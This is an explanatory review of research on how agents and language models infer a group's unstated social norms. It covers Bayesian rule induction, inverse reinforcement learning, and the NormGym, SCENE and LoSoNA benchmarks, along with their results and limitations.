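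A norm applies to everyone in the room, so it can explain shared behavior more simply than many individual tastes can. If a visitor sees ten diners return their trays, all ten could happen to enjoy doing so, but a single norm is a simpler explanation. The evidence is stronger the more inconvenient the act is, because fewer people would do it just because they wanted to.

### Updating a belief in a ban

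Suppose a newcomer to a college thinks there is a 10% chance that members may not walk across the lawn. If there is a ban, members avoid the lawn with probability 0.95 each time they could take the shortcut. If there is no ban, they avoid it with probability 0.5. Bayes' rule combines these figures:

P(ban | action) = P(action | ban) × P(ban) / [P(action | ban) × P(ban) + P(action | no ban) × P(no ban)]

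The table follows the newcomer's belief through three events.

| What the newcomer sees | Probability if there is a ban | Probability if there is no ban | Belief in the ban afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five members avoid the lawn | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| A sixth walks across it | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Someone punishes the sixth | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.92 |

The newcomer ends up more confident that there is a ban than before the violation, without having stepped on the grass. Each avoidance multiplies the odds of a ban by 1.9, while the punishment multiplies them by 40, so one punishment is as strong evidence as almost six avoidances. If nobody had reacted to the violation, the newcomer's belief in a ban would have fallen to about 0.05.

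How much the newcomer learns depends on how members would behave without a ban. If the lawn were so muddy that 90% of people would walk around it anyway, seeing members avoid it five times would raise the newcomer's belief in a ban only from 0.10 to 0.13.

People seem to reason in roughly this way. Tan and Ong asked 200 Americans about two illustrated stories, one about returning a tray and one about littering. In both, participants thought a norm less likely after seeing someone violate it, and more likely again if a bystander objected. Three models that included both norms and personal desires matched people's judgments well, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.98. In the tray story, however, a model with desires alone reached 0.94, so the evidence for including norms comes mainly from the litter story.

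### How an agent can learn rules by watching

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that infer norms from what others do. They adapted Melting Pot, Google DeepMind's collection of multi-agent games, to create a world where agents gather apples. Apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, but more slowly as a river becomes polluted, so someone has to clean it. Each agent has a marked territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

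The learner starts with 68 candidate rules, which the researchers generated by combining features of the world with different numerical thresholds. Thirty-one are bans, such as "don't step onto an apple on someone else's territory", and 37 are obligations, such as "if you look like a cleaner and the river is more than 30% dirty, clean it". The learner gives each rule a starting probability of 0.05.

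The learning agent then assumes that the other agents all know the same rules and usually follow them while pursuing their own interests. This way, it doesn't have to work out what each agent believes about the rules.

For each candidate rule, the learner plans from another agent's point of view and calculates how valuable each available action would be if the rule held. It expects better actions to be more likely, and updates its belief according to what the agent does:

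P(action | rule) ∝ exp(Q(action | rule))

new P(rule) ∝ P(action | rule) × old P(rule)

Here Q is the value of the action, including any penalty for breaking the rule, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

A simplified case, which ignores later consequences, shows why behaviour against self-interest is evidence of a ban. An agent can either take an apple from a neighbour's territory or walk past it. The apple is worth 1 point, and breaking a rule loses the agent 1 point. Without a ban, taking the apple is worth 1 and walking past is worth 0, so the learner expects the agent to walk past 27% of the time. With a ban, both actions are worth 0, so the learner expects the agent to walk past 50% of the time. Each apple left behind multiplies the odds of a ban by about 1.9, and ten would raise the learner's estimated probability of a ban from 0.05 to 0.96. An agent that walks past bare ground provides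 no evidence, because it had nothing to gain by stopping.

The learner updates each rule separately, as if it were the only one, because considering every combination of 68 rules would mean comparing about 300 billion billion sets.

Finally, the learner has to act on its beliefs. In some experiments it followed every rule to which it gave a probability of at least 0.95. In others it drew a random set of rules, with more probable rules more likely to be included, followed them for 10 or 15 steps, and then drew a new set. The researchers gave all the agents a built-in motive to obey the rules they believed in, so the experiments test whether agents can discover a norm, not whether they would follow it against their own interests.

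### Fast learning, with many imaginary rules

In the first experiment, one learner joined three experienced agents that followed five norms. It learned most of the norms within 300 steps. Oldenburg and Tan note that earlier reinforcement learners needed millions, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because their learner began with a list of possible rules, a full view of the world and a good model of how it worked. Köster and colleagues' agents had to learn even basic skills, such as moving and aiming, from the pixels around them.

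The learner did badly on a rule that farmers must pay cleaners, giving it a probability of only about 0.4 after 300 steps. To pay a cleaner, a farmer had to chase it with apples, and often failed. The learner tended to treat these failures as evidence that the obligation didn't exist, although many real obligations are hard to meet.

It also accepted many rules that nobody was following. By the end, it had found 83% of the five real norms on average, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. It had therefore accepted roughly four real norms and nine false ones. More observation made this worse, since 47% of the accepted rules had been real a quarter of the way through.

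Some of the imaginary rules were near-copies of real ones, such as the same cleaning duty with a threshold of 40% dirt instead of 30%. Because the learner judged each rule separately, it couldn't tell that another rule already explained the behaviour. Other imaginary rules covered situations that never happened. For example, the learner inferred that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% dirty, because the cleaners never let it get that dirty. Such a rule does no harm while the river is clean, but if the cleaners fell behind, the learner might stand still when the group most needed its help.

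### Passing norms on and forming new ones

Norms can also outlast the agents that first followed them. In another experiment, Oldenburg and Tan started with three experienced agents and three learners, and replaced each agent with a newcomer when its lifespan ended. A ban on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations disappeared even when agents lived for 600.

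Every agent had to respect the ban, so a newcomer could learn it from all five others. When an obligation applied only to cleaners, a new cleaner had only one example to learn from. The agents also redrew their set of rules every 10 steps, so they often abandoned an obligation halfway through, which gave newcomers even less to observe.

Groups with no experienced members could agree on norms. Three learners started by assigning a low probability to every rule and tried out rules at random. When one happened to follow a rule, the others took this as evidence that the rule existed and became more likely to follow it themselves. Their beliefs differed at first, but within 300 steps all three were confident that the same few rules existed.

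To check whether all the agents agreed, the researchers used the geometric mean of their beliefs, which stays low if even one agent is doubtful. If two agents give a rule a probability of 0.9 and the third gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.60 but the geometric mean is 0.20. The ordinary average rose gradually, and then the geometric mean rose sharply as the last doubtful agents came to believe the rule.

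The agents had no particular reason to settle on useful rules. In about 61% of runs, they agreed that egalitarians should clean the river, which helps everyone, and in about 46%, they agreed not to move while facing east. Each learner assumed that the others already knew the norms, so it mistook their guesses for knowledge, and its motive to obey then kept the rule going. That assumption is reasonable in an established group but false in a new one.

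### Where inference from behaviour breaks down

Like the model in the blue-mug example, this kind of learner can't discover a rule that isn't on its list. Suppose the apple gatherers' real norm was to stay out of any orchard where someone else was already picking. None of the 68 candidates describes this, so the learner would probably become more confident in whichever came closest, such as the ban on taking apples from other agents' territory. It would then avoid empty orchards that it was free to use. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that a language model could supply the starting probabilities for rules written in ordinary language, which would make the list much longer but still incomplete.

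The assumption that everyone shares the same norms can also fail. Suppose half of the college's members think that walking on the lawn is forbidden and the other half have never heard of the rule. Members would avoid the lawn about 73% of the time. If the newcomer saw seven members avoid it and three walk across without any reaction, the same update would lower the belief in a ban from 0.10 to about 0.01. The newcomer would conclude that no rule existed, and would soon walk on the lawn and offend the members who think it is forbidden. A candidate norm such as "fellows may not walk on the lawn" could solve this, but only if the newcomer could tell who belonged to which group.

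Finally, people may behave alike for reasons unrelated to a norm. Suppose the newcomer doesn't realise that the lawn is muddy and still assumes that half of all members would cross it if they were allowed to. Seeing people avoid the lawn ten times would then raise the newcomer's belief in a ban from 0.10 to 0.99, even though everyone was only protecting their shoes. Watching for longer doesn't correct this mistake, but asking someone or seeing what happens on a dry day might.

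Oldenburg and Tan think that competent agents would also need to reason afresh when a learned rule doesn't suit a new situation.

### Learning whom the group listens to

If a group's members follow the instructions of a particular elder or committee, a newcomer can learn whose instructions count and follow those, instead of working out the group's rules one by one. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) presents an addition to language-model agents designed for this purpose. Such agents may well need the help, since Li and colleagues found that language models' beliefs about a norm hardly improve when the models watch others comply.

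The agent, which ran on GPT-4, arrived in a simulated village called Skymeadow with instructions to be a good citizen. Villagers could harvest five kinds of fruit, and everyone was supposed to harvest the same one. At the start of each round, one or more chieftains announced which fruit to harvest. The other villagers followed a script and criticised anyone who made the wrong choice.

Before the agent acts, the module prompts the language model to predict whether the community would criticise a possible action and whether each chieftain would. Chieftains whose judgments match the community's gain influence over the agent's later predictions, while the others lose it. For example, if each mismatch halved a chieftain's influence, three mismatches would leave it with an eighth of what it started with.

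In one experiment, the other villagers all ignored the only chieftain. An agent with the module still followed the chieftain when there was only one other villager, but almost never when there were five. An agent without it often kept obeying the chieftain despite the criticism. In a second experiment, there were several chieftains and the other villagers all followed the same one. The agent with the module made the choice this chieftain had announced at least 90% of the time in every version, while the agent without it often failed to settle on that choice.

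This kind of learning should make it easier to adapt to new instructions. If the chieftain switches from apples to plums, an agent that has learned whom to follow can switch at once, while one that has learned "harvest apples" has to start again. But the evidence is limited. Sarkar and colleagues ran each version only three times, and all the villagers who followed a chieftain followed the same one, whereas real groups may listen to different people on different subjects. The researchers also told the agents that harvesting the same fruit would help the village but gave them no payoff from the harvest, so the agents had no incentive to free-ride.

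### Learning how much people value helping

Some behaviour is a matter of degree, such as how much help people usually give a stranger. An agent can try to infer from such behaviour how strongly people value an outcome. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for rewards that would explain the behaviour.

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used this method on a cooking game played by 300 American adults, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each player made onion soup in one half of a kitchen. A second cook, secretly controlled by a computer, had to walk much further for onions and called for help. The player could leave an onion on a counter between the two halves, but this took time away from making soup. In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants 0.14.

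The researchers trained a separate agent on each group's play. The training procedure estimates how much reward the players got from different features of the game, such as an onion in their own pot or in the other cook's hands. It trains an agent to maximise the estimated reward, compares the agent's movements with the players', and adjusts the estimate to reduce the difference. On a scale where an onion in one's own pot was worth 1, the estimated reward for an onion in the other cook's hands was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group.

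These values carried over to six new kitchen layouts, where the agent trained on Latino participants always put a higher relative value on sharing. That agent also donated more often in a different game, in which an agent with a regular income could give money to a poorer one. However, the researchers made this transfer possible by deciding themselves that an onion in the cooking game corresponded to money in the new one. They didn't ask people to play the donation game, so nobody knows whether the two human groups would have differed in the same way.

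The difference between the groups is also weak evidence of a cultural norm. Women made up 78% of the White group but only 52% of the Latino group, and gender influenced how people played. Participants received the same pay however many soups they delivered, so they lost only points by sharing. Behaviour also changed quickly, as people who received help from the computer in the second round shared about twice as much in the third as in the first.

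More fundamentally, the method treats everything people do as a result of what they value, so it can't tell apart someone who enjoys helping and someone who helps because others expect it. Tan and Ong's models were built to make this distinction. An agent that learned only the reward might keep giving onions away in a kitchen where everybody considered this a nuisance.

### Giving way at a crossing

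Drivers and pedestrians have only seconds to judge what the other will do. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, both heading for the same crossing. Each player starts with 50 points and loses some by speeding up or slowing down. Whoever crosses first gains 50. If they collide, the pedestrian ends with −150 and the driver with −100. A pair can therefore earn at most 150 points together, while a crash leaves them with a combined −250.

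The researchers recorded 3,456 crossings by 96 people and compared successful ones with failures. They drew three principles from the comparison.

*Outcome predictability* means that it soon becomes clear who will go first. The researchers trained a neural network to estimate the probabilities that the pedestrian goes first, that the car goes first, and that they collide. They measured the remaining uncertainty as the entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p log₂ p. The entropy is 1.58 bits if all three outcomes are equally likely, and about 0.57 bits if one has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each. In good crossings, the entropy fell early.

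*Value alignment* means that one player presses ahead while the other gives way. The researchers scored each player from 0° (self-interested) to 90° (altruistic). In good crossings, the two players' scores added up to about 90°. Because the scores were calculated from speeds and distances, they measure how assertively a player moved, not what the player cared about.

*Advantage awareness* means that the player who starts closer or faster usually goes first. This gives two otherwise identical agents a way to decide which should yield. When two copies of the same artificial agent played together, they scored much better if they followed this principle.

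Language models coordinated poorly with recordings of human players when given only a neutral description of the game. Three of the five models tested had a higher risk of collision than people but were no more likely to cross first. GPT-5.4-Mini was safer than people but yielded too often. Adding the three principles to the prompt generally improved the balance between safety and speed.

The models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small neural networks to copy the decisions of one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, under four prompts. These networks then played against 24 new participants. Pairs with the norm-informed network earned almost four times as many points in total as pairs with the network based on the neutral prompt, and 43% more than pairs of people had earned in the original experiment. The human players themselves also scored higher with the norm-informed network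 than with any of the others.

The fourfold improvement partly reflects how badly the neutral version did. The norm-informed network earned only 12% more than one based on a prompt that simply stressed the fear of collisions. The norm-informed prompt also included running calculations of uncertainty and assertiveness that the other prompts lacked, so some of the gain may have come from better information.

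Yang and colleagues also trained networks to copy human players directly, but none did as well as the norm-informed network. A network trained only on the best crossings did worse than those trained on a wider range, probably because its data lacked examples of people recovering from a bad start. The researchers conclude that imitation can't recover the logic of human coordination. But the same recordings did contain the principles, which the researchers found through their own analysis and then gave to the agents.

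Unlike people on a real street, players in the game could only change their speed along a fixed straight line, so they couldn't step aside, wave or make eye contact. They also couldn't punish a rude partner, and the study didn't test whether they thought anyone had broken a rule. The principles may therefore describe successful coordination more than a social norm. Some of the advice also depends on the scoring. The prompt encouraged drivers to be more assertive than pedestrians because drivers lost fewer points in a crash. Following that advice would be dangerous at a crossing where drivers are expected to stop.

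## How well language-model agents learn an unfamiliar group's norm

Oldenburg and Tan's learner could find a norm only if it was one of the 68 on its list. A language model can consider any rule it can put into words, so in principle it could join a group, watch for a while and write down the local norm. Three benchmarks from 2026 test this by putting a model among characters who follow a norm that nobody explains to it. In NormGym (Li and colleagues, 2026), the model walks around a simulated room and sees which agents receive penalties. In SCENE (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026), it joins a group chat whose members react when it gets something wrong. In LoSoNA (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026), it reads a chat already under way and writes a single reply. The top score was 55% in NormGym and 84% in LoSoNA, and much of the difference probably comes from how the tests work.

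### A hidden rule in a café

In NormGym, six to ten agents move around a grid laid out as a café. The newcomer has two errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving by a door. It earns 10 points for each errand, and loses 0.1 points for each step and 5 for walking into someone. If it breaks the hidden norm, it loses 20 points and a red cross marks it for one step. The forbidden move still goes through, so the newcomer can't find the rule just by noticing which moves are blocked.

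The 50 norms belong to four families:

- Access norms restrict where agents may go. For example, everyone must leave by the left door.
- Procedure norms restrict how or when an agent acts. For example, nobody may move on two turns in a row.
- Coordination norms depend on where the others are. In NormGym, these are all queue shapes, such as a line that zigzags away from the counter.
- Allocation norms govern shared resources. For example, at most two agents may be in a marked zone, or each shirt colour has its own seating area.

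All of them are silly rules.

The model learns for 200 steps in the café. At each step it receives a picture and a description of the scene, then moves and revises its written guess of the norm. One of the other characters always takes the shortest route and ignores the norm, so the model can observe violations. Li and colleagues then freeze the model's last guess and run six new episodes per norm, three in the café and three in another setting, such as a bank or a library. They arrange each episode so that the shortest route breaks the norm.

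The main score is joint success, the share of test episodes in which the model completes both errands without any violations. A model would score zero if it stood still, even though it would break few rules, or if it ran its errands efficiently but ignored the norm.

### Discovering a norm and following a stated one

The table shows joint success in the café.

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms |
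|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% |
| Best person on each norm | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88% |

Four smaller open models scored between 0% and 3.3%.

Claude Opus 5, the strongest model, completed 95.7% of its goals, so the errands themselves were easy for it. Finding the norm was harder. About five in six of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures disappeared when the researchers stated the norm. Stating it helped most with queues, where GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 20.8% to 91.7%. A newcomer has to compare several agents' positions over time to recognise an unusual queue, whereas a single penalty at a door reveals much about a rule on doors. Claude Opus 5 did much better with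 queues and worse with shared resources, so no family of norms was hardest for every model.

What Claude Opus 5 had learned was not tied to the café's floor plan. It still scored 51.3% in settings it had never seen.

The human figure is based on only the best result for each norm, because Li and colleagues wanted to check that the tasks were solvable. They recruited 50 people, who each tried two of the 25 norms, so about four people attempted each one. If all the norms were equally hard and each person had a 41% chance of solving one, at least one of the four people would succeed on 88% of the norms. The average participant may therefore have done no better than the strongest models.

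### Learning from one's own penalties

The stronger models' written guesses about the norm improved quickly during the first 50 steps but hardly at all afterward, which would be an even greater handicap if the norm changed. The models kept breaking the norm and losing points, which gave them plenty of further evidence. Li and colleagues suggest that the models settled too early on an incomplete belief or made little use of later evidence.

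The guesses improved most after a model's own violations, less after someone else's, and almost never after other agents complied. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must not move when they are within six squares of someone from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that this rule would have forbidden, all without penalty. The model revised its guess only after it received a penalty itself. By the Bayesian standard, it should have done so far sooner, because even if half of all violations went unpunished, ten unpunished moves would have cut the odds that the rule existed by a factor of about 1,000.

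The design of the test may explain part of this. The model's memory contained the last ten steps and up to five earlier steps in which it had received a penalty itself. Penalties to other agents appeared only as a red cross in the current picture, so they disappeared from the model's input after one step unless the model wrote about them. A fuller record might help models learn from others. But the missing record is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because about three new moves contradicted GPT-5.6 Sol's false belief at every step.

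People seem to approach the task differently. Most participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

### Telling a norm from a habit

An agent could score well by copying whatever everyone else does, without working out which behaviour the group enforces. To test for this, Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other characters an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as leaving by the same door or pausing after every move. The model still scored 100% on six of the norms and never named the habit as the norm. It did worse on the other two, which were rules about forbidden doors. In one, it took the pauses as a sign that agents were queueing and giving way to each other.

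Even successful models often inferred rules that didn't exist. Claude Opus 5's final guesses frequently listed four or more rules. Of all the rules it stated, 43% were invented and another 29% only repeated its instructions, such as to avoid collisions. In one case it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added a compulsory exit route and several areas to stay out of. Oldenburg and Tan's learner had the same problem. NormGym penalizes invented rules only if they stop the newcomer from finishing its errands, but an agent that avoided half of a real workplace for no reason would be a nuisance.

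Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, found much more copying. In their experiment, a small language model joins two others discussing difficult exam questions. The two share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden norm, such as including a star emoji or writing "drendal" instead of "and". Otherwise they answer "No response." The newcomer rarely found the norm from a record of the last ten discussions alone, even when the researchers used a much stronger model. It did better when a separate component studied the others' messages and edited the newcomer's draft to fit them, but the results varied greatly with the type of norm and the model the component used.

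The researchers then gave individual members harmless habits that nobody enforced. The component copied these too, often at a higher rate than it followed the norm. In one example, the norm required a particular symbol, but the component's written rule also required a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish".

Copying everything is a reasonable strategy when it does no harm, because a message with four markers gets the newcomer into the discussion as reliably as a message with only the right one. Wynn and colleagues made copying harmful by limiting the newcomer to 200 words and giving the other members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. According to research they cite, young children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside, but the models did not become more selective. With Gemma 4 31B, the best model they tried, both norm-following and correct answers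 fell by more than half.

These results conflict with the NormGym test less than they seem to. Li and colleagues tested one strong model on norms it had already mastered, which probably made the habits easier to ignore. In NormGym, the newcomer could also see exactly which move had drawn a penalty, whereas an agent that gets "No response" can't tell from it what was wrong with its message. Models seem to separate norms from habits fairly well when it is clear what a sanction is for, and poorly when it isn't. Unclear sanctions may be more common, since people often show disapproval by going quiet.

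### Training a model to learn norms

Li and colleagues also tried to improve norm learning by fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, which came from the same four families. They compared four exercises: picking the norm from a list, choosing a permitted move, judging whether another agent's move broke the norm, and a mixture of the last two.

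The model got much better at the exercises, even with norms it had not trained on. For example, its accuracy at judging other agents' moves rose from 53.4% to 79.9%. Little of this improvement carried over to the full test. The mixed exercise raised joint success from 0% to 13.7% (7 of 51 episodes), and the other exercises raised it to at most 3.9%. After training, the model's guesses still barely changed when it saw how others behaved or were treated. A larger model might benefit more, but the result shows that an agent can learn to judge single moves without learning to gather evidence over a whole visit.

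The reinforcement learners did poorly for a different reason. Li and colleagues trained two versions with different neural networks. When the reward counted only errands and speed, they completed at least 98% of their goals in the café, usually by breaking the norm. When the researchers added penalties for violations and collisions, the learners completed only 10.7% and 16.0% of their goals. They waited on more than half of their steps, and in about a fifth of the test episodes they only waited. An agent loses 10 points for standing still through a whole test episode and 20 for a single violation, so waiting is an attractive choice if it can't tell what it is being punished for. After a million training steps per norm, their joint success was 8.0% and 12.7%.

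### Sanctions in a group chat

SCENE shows disapproval through reactions in a group chat rather than with a red cross, which few real groups use. The model joins three or four other characters, all played by another language model, Gemini 3 Flash. The characters know the norm and are told never to state it. The norm might be that people answer simple questions in one line, or that friends respond to bad news with dark humour instead of sympathy. If the model breaks the norm, the others object in one of six ways, such as ignoring the message, reacting with an eye-roll emoji, parodying it or saying directly what was wrong. The model isn't told that there is a norm or a test. It can send a message, add an emoji reaction or stay silent, and a chat lasts at most eight turns.

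Jacniacki and Bilski ran 1,000 chats with each of six models and measured how often a model backed down within three turns of a sanction, for example by apologising or changing its tone. Claude Opus 4.7 did so 84.3% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79.7%, while the other four models ranged from 57.6% to 71.9%. Models responded to 80.4% of direct objections but only 61.4% of parodies, which they may not have recognised as criticism.

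Backing down doesn't require knowing what the norm is, since an agent can apologise to anyone who seems annoyed. Some of the labels are also doubtful. In one published chat where the norm is short answers, Claude Opus 4.7 writes a 15-word reply to a question about a software fault, and a colleague moves on without acknowledging it. Gemini 3 Flash, which also judged the chats, counted this as a sanction. It then counted Claude's next message as a repair for being concise, although that message was longer than the one that had broken the norm.

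Jacniacki and Bilski also tested whether models learn by observation. For each chat in which the model broke the norm, they counted how many times the other characters had demonstrated it before the first violation, then correlated that count with the share of the model's later actions that also broke the norm. For Claude Opus 4.7, more demonstrations went with fewer later violations (a correlation of −0.33). The correlation was −0.24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and close to zero for the other four models.

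The researchers treat this as evidence that the two stronger models adapt to what they see. But some norms may happen to suit a model's usual style. In those chats, even a model that had learned nothing would tend to first violate the norm late, after many demonstrations, and rarely violate it again. This doesn't easily explain why the other four models, which faced the same kinds of norms, showed no correlation. Still, the correlations are modest, and an experiment that varied the number of demonstrations directly would be more convincing.

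Models follow a group's norm more reliably when it matches their usual style. Jacniacki and Bilski arranged their 14 norms in opposing pairs, so that a habit that satisfied one group would violate another's norm. On average, the models complied 99.3% of the time when a group used first names and casual language, but only 64.3% when it expected formal address. All six models had this bias. They also did better in groups that wanted full answers (91.3%) than in groups that wanted brief ones (81.7%). A test that included only the groups that preferred informal language or full answers would have overstated the models' ability to adapt.

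### Failing to infer a norm or failing to look for one

A model that breaks a norm in SCENE may have been unable to work it out, or may never have considered that there was one. LoSoNA, also from the company Humalike, helps separate these explanations. In LoSoNA, which has no sanctions, the model reads a chat of 20 to 34 messages in which the other participants demonstrate a norm two or three times, and then replies to the last message.

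In one chat, colleagues answer every how-to question by pointing to a document. For example, when someone asks which build option skips the cache, a colleague names the file that explains it. Later, someone asks which category to use for an education allowance. One model broke the norm by naming the category, while another followed it by writing that the answer was in the company's HR wiki.

Winiarek and colleagues tested eight models on 38 such chats with four different prompts. In the plain prompt, the researchers asked only for the next message. In the most informative one, they added that there "may be a repeated local pattern or norm" in the conversation, without saying what it was, and told the model to reply only to the latest message and use the earlier chat to understand how the group tends to respond. A model passed a chat if at least two of its three replies followed the norm.

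| | Plain prompt | Prompt that mentions a possible norm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 23.7% | 23.7% |

With the prompt that mentioned a possible norm, Claude Fable 5 failed about two-thirds less often and Gemini 3.1 Pro about three-quarters less often. The chats were the same, so these models could already infer most of the norms but usually did not act on them unprompted. Asking them to fit in with the group's tone and "local habits" was not enough, and Claude Fable 5 scored 44.7% with that prompt, slightly less than with the plain one. That prompt was otherwise worded much like the one that mentioned a norm, so the suggestion that the chat contained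 a pattern to find seems to be what helped.

The explanation is less clear for GPT-5.5 and the weaker models, which may have looked for a pattern and missed it, or may have found the hint too vague to prompt a search. During development, Winiarek and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models to find earlier messages like the last one and imitate the replies. Scores with such prompts could come close to 100%. Models can therefore copy a pattern once someone explains the method, but an agent in a real group would have to think of the method on its own.

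Some failures may occur because a model declines to follow a norm it has learned. LoSoNA's norms include meeting bad news with sarcastic enthusiasm and never apologising for an obvious mistake, and a model could notice two sarcastic replies and still respond kindly. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) reports such selective conformity in Claude Opus 5.5, which copied its group's generosity to outsiders but not its favouritism towards members. Two or three examples in a chat of about 27 messages are also weak evidence of a rule. Winiarek and colleagues didn't test any people, so nobody knows how many human newcomers would have picked it up.

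The test used only 38 chats, so each one changes a model's score by 2.6 percentage points. The range of uncertainty for Claude Fable 5 is 32% to 63% with the plain prompt and 68% to 92% with the hint. The improvement is probably real, but small differences between models could easily be due to chance. The researchers also left out chats in which an earlier Gemini model followed the norm without seeing it demonstrated. This makes the plain-prompt scores lower than they would be in an ordinary mix of chats, perhaps especially for Gemini.

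Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all the replies, including its own. The researchers checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 85. In most of the disagreements, the judge was too strict. It passed 29% of the replies, while the researchers passed 38%, so the scores may be somewhat too low. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, produced the same overall pattern, so the effect of the hint doesn't seem to depend on which model did the judging.

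*Know Your Place* describes a related problem in Chinese language models. The models in the study failed to respond adequately to differences in power, emotional state and knowledge in natural conversation, where they weren't told what role or style to adopt. Earlier research had found that models adapt well when given such instructions.

### Why the benchmarks seem to disagree

NormGym suggests that models learn little from watching others. In LoSoNA, however, models can learn only by watching others, and two models passed more than 80% of the chats. Several differences between the benchmarks could explain the apparent conflict.

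| | NormGym | SCENE | LoSoNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model told to look for a norm? | Yes | No | Only hinted at, in one prompt |
| Sanctions | Clear penalties for anyone's violation | Social reactions, often indirect | None |
| Others' past behaviour in the input | Last ten steps | Whole chat | Whole chat |
| Type of norm | Arbitrary rules about movement | Manners in conversation | Manners in conversation |

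NormGym explicitly tells models to infer the group's norm, so their low scores on it can't be due to failing to look for one. That failure was the main obstacle for Claude Fable 5 in LoSoNA.

Differences between the norms probably account for much of the gap. A model's training data includes many conversations in which people are curt, formal or sarcastic, so a couple of examples may be enough for it to reproduce one of those styles. The data includes little about cafés where the queue must form a staircase. The chats also contain behavior the model can imitate, such as a reply that points to a document, whereas many of NormGym's norms are bans, which a newcomer has to infer from what nobody does. Until someone breaks the rule, a newcomer can't tell whether using the bottom door is banned or no one has happened to need it.

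Memory may also matter. A chat keeps the text of every demonstration available to the model, whereas NormGym removes most of what happened more than ten steps ago. No experiment has yet varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unclear. Only one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was tested on all three benchmarks. It scored 24.0% in NormGym and 84.2% in LoSoNA with the hint, so the choice of models probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

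An agent joining a real group would first have to suspect that a norm exists, as in the chats, and then sometimes work out a rule unlike any it has read about, as in NormGym. Telling the agent to look for local norms is an easy remedy for the first problem, at least for some models. Neither better instructions nor fine-tuning has yet helped much with the second.

### From arbitrary rules to cooperative norms

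These benchmarks test whether a model can discover a norm, but barely test whether it would make a sacrifice to follow one. In NormGym, a newcomer loses more by violating a norm than it could gain from any shortcut, so complying is always in its interest once it knows the rule. Chat norms require even less sacrifice, since a short answer is no harder to write than a long one. In a public goods game, by contrast, a player may know the norm perfectly and still do better by free-riding.

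A cooperative norm might be easier to discover than an arbitrary one, because a newcomer can guess its purpose and people have written a great deal about sharing and taking turns. But a model that quickly realises that fishers share their catch may take much longer to find out whether they share half or only the surplus. In NormGym, a guess that is nearly right can still lead to a violation.

LoSoNA's closest example of a norm of this kind is that bystanders defend anyone who is attacked in the chat. In one chat, a member of a running group mocks slower runners, and the others tell him to stop. When he mocks another member, the model, as the newcomer, is supposed to help defend that member. Following this norm means enforcing good behaviour on someone else's behalf, much like third-party punishment. Even Qwen 2.5 72B, one of the weakest models, followed the norm with the plain prompt, perhaps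 because it would have defended the victim anyway. There are only two such chats, and each ends with the model's reply, so speaking up never leads to a quarrel.

The groups are also less responsive than real ones. NormGym's other characters follow a fixed script, and the characters in SCENE have instructions to uphold the norm whatever the newcomer does. Anagnou and Salge argue that a norm requires that members can influence one another. By that standard, the newcomer is learning the rules of an environment that contains other characters. It cannot weaken the norm by ignoring it, strengthen it by objecting to violations, or persuade anyone to change it.

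The three papers contain no scores for models released since these tests. The newest models in NormGym are Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the newest in LoSoNA is Claude Fable 5. Newer models may well score higher. A higher score in NormGym would be informative because its norms are hard to guess and the simulation detects violations without a language model as judge. In LoSoNA, a higher score with the plain prompt would be more informative than one with the hint, because it would show that a model had started to look for local norms without a reminder.

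## Norms that form among AI agents

In NormGym and the chat benchmarks, the newcomer could not change the norm it was learning. Researchers have also put agents together with no norm in place, to see whether one forms. Agents that run on the same language model may act alike only because they are copies of one another, so similar behaviour is not enough evidence that a norm has formed.

### Three tests for a norm

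Anagnou and Salge propose three tests that depend only on how a group behaves, not on how its members think:

- Regularity: behaviour in the group becomes more uniform.
- Social maintenance: the pattern disappears when members can no longer affect anything that matters to one another. A pattern that survives still counts if the same community used to enforce it.
- Multiple equilibria: groups that start under similar conditions can settle on different patterns.

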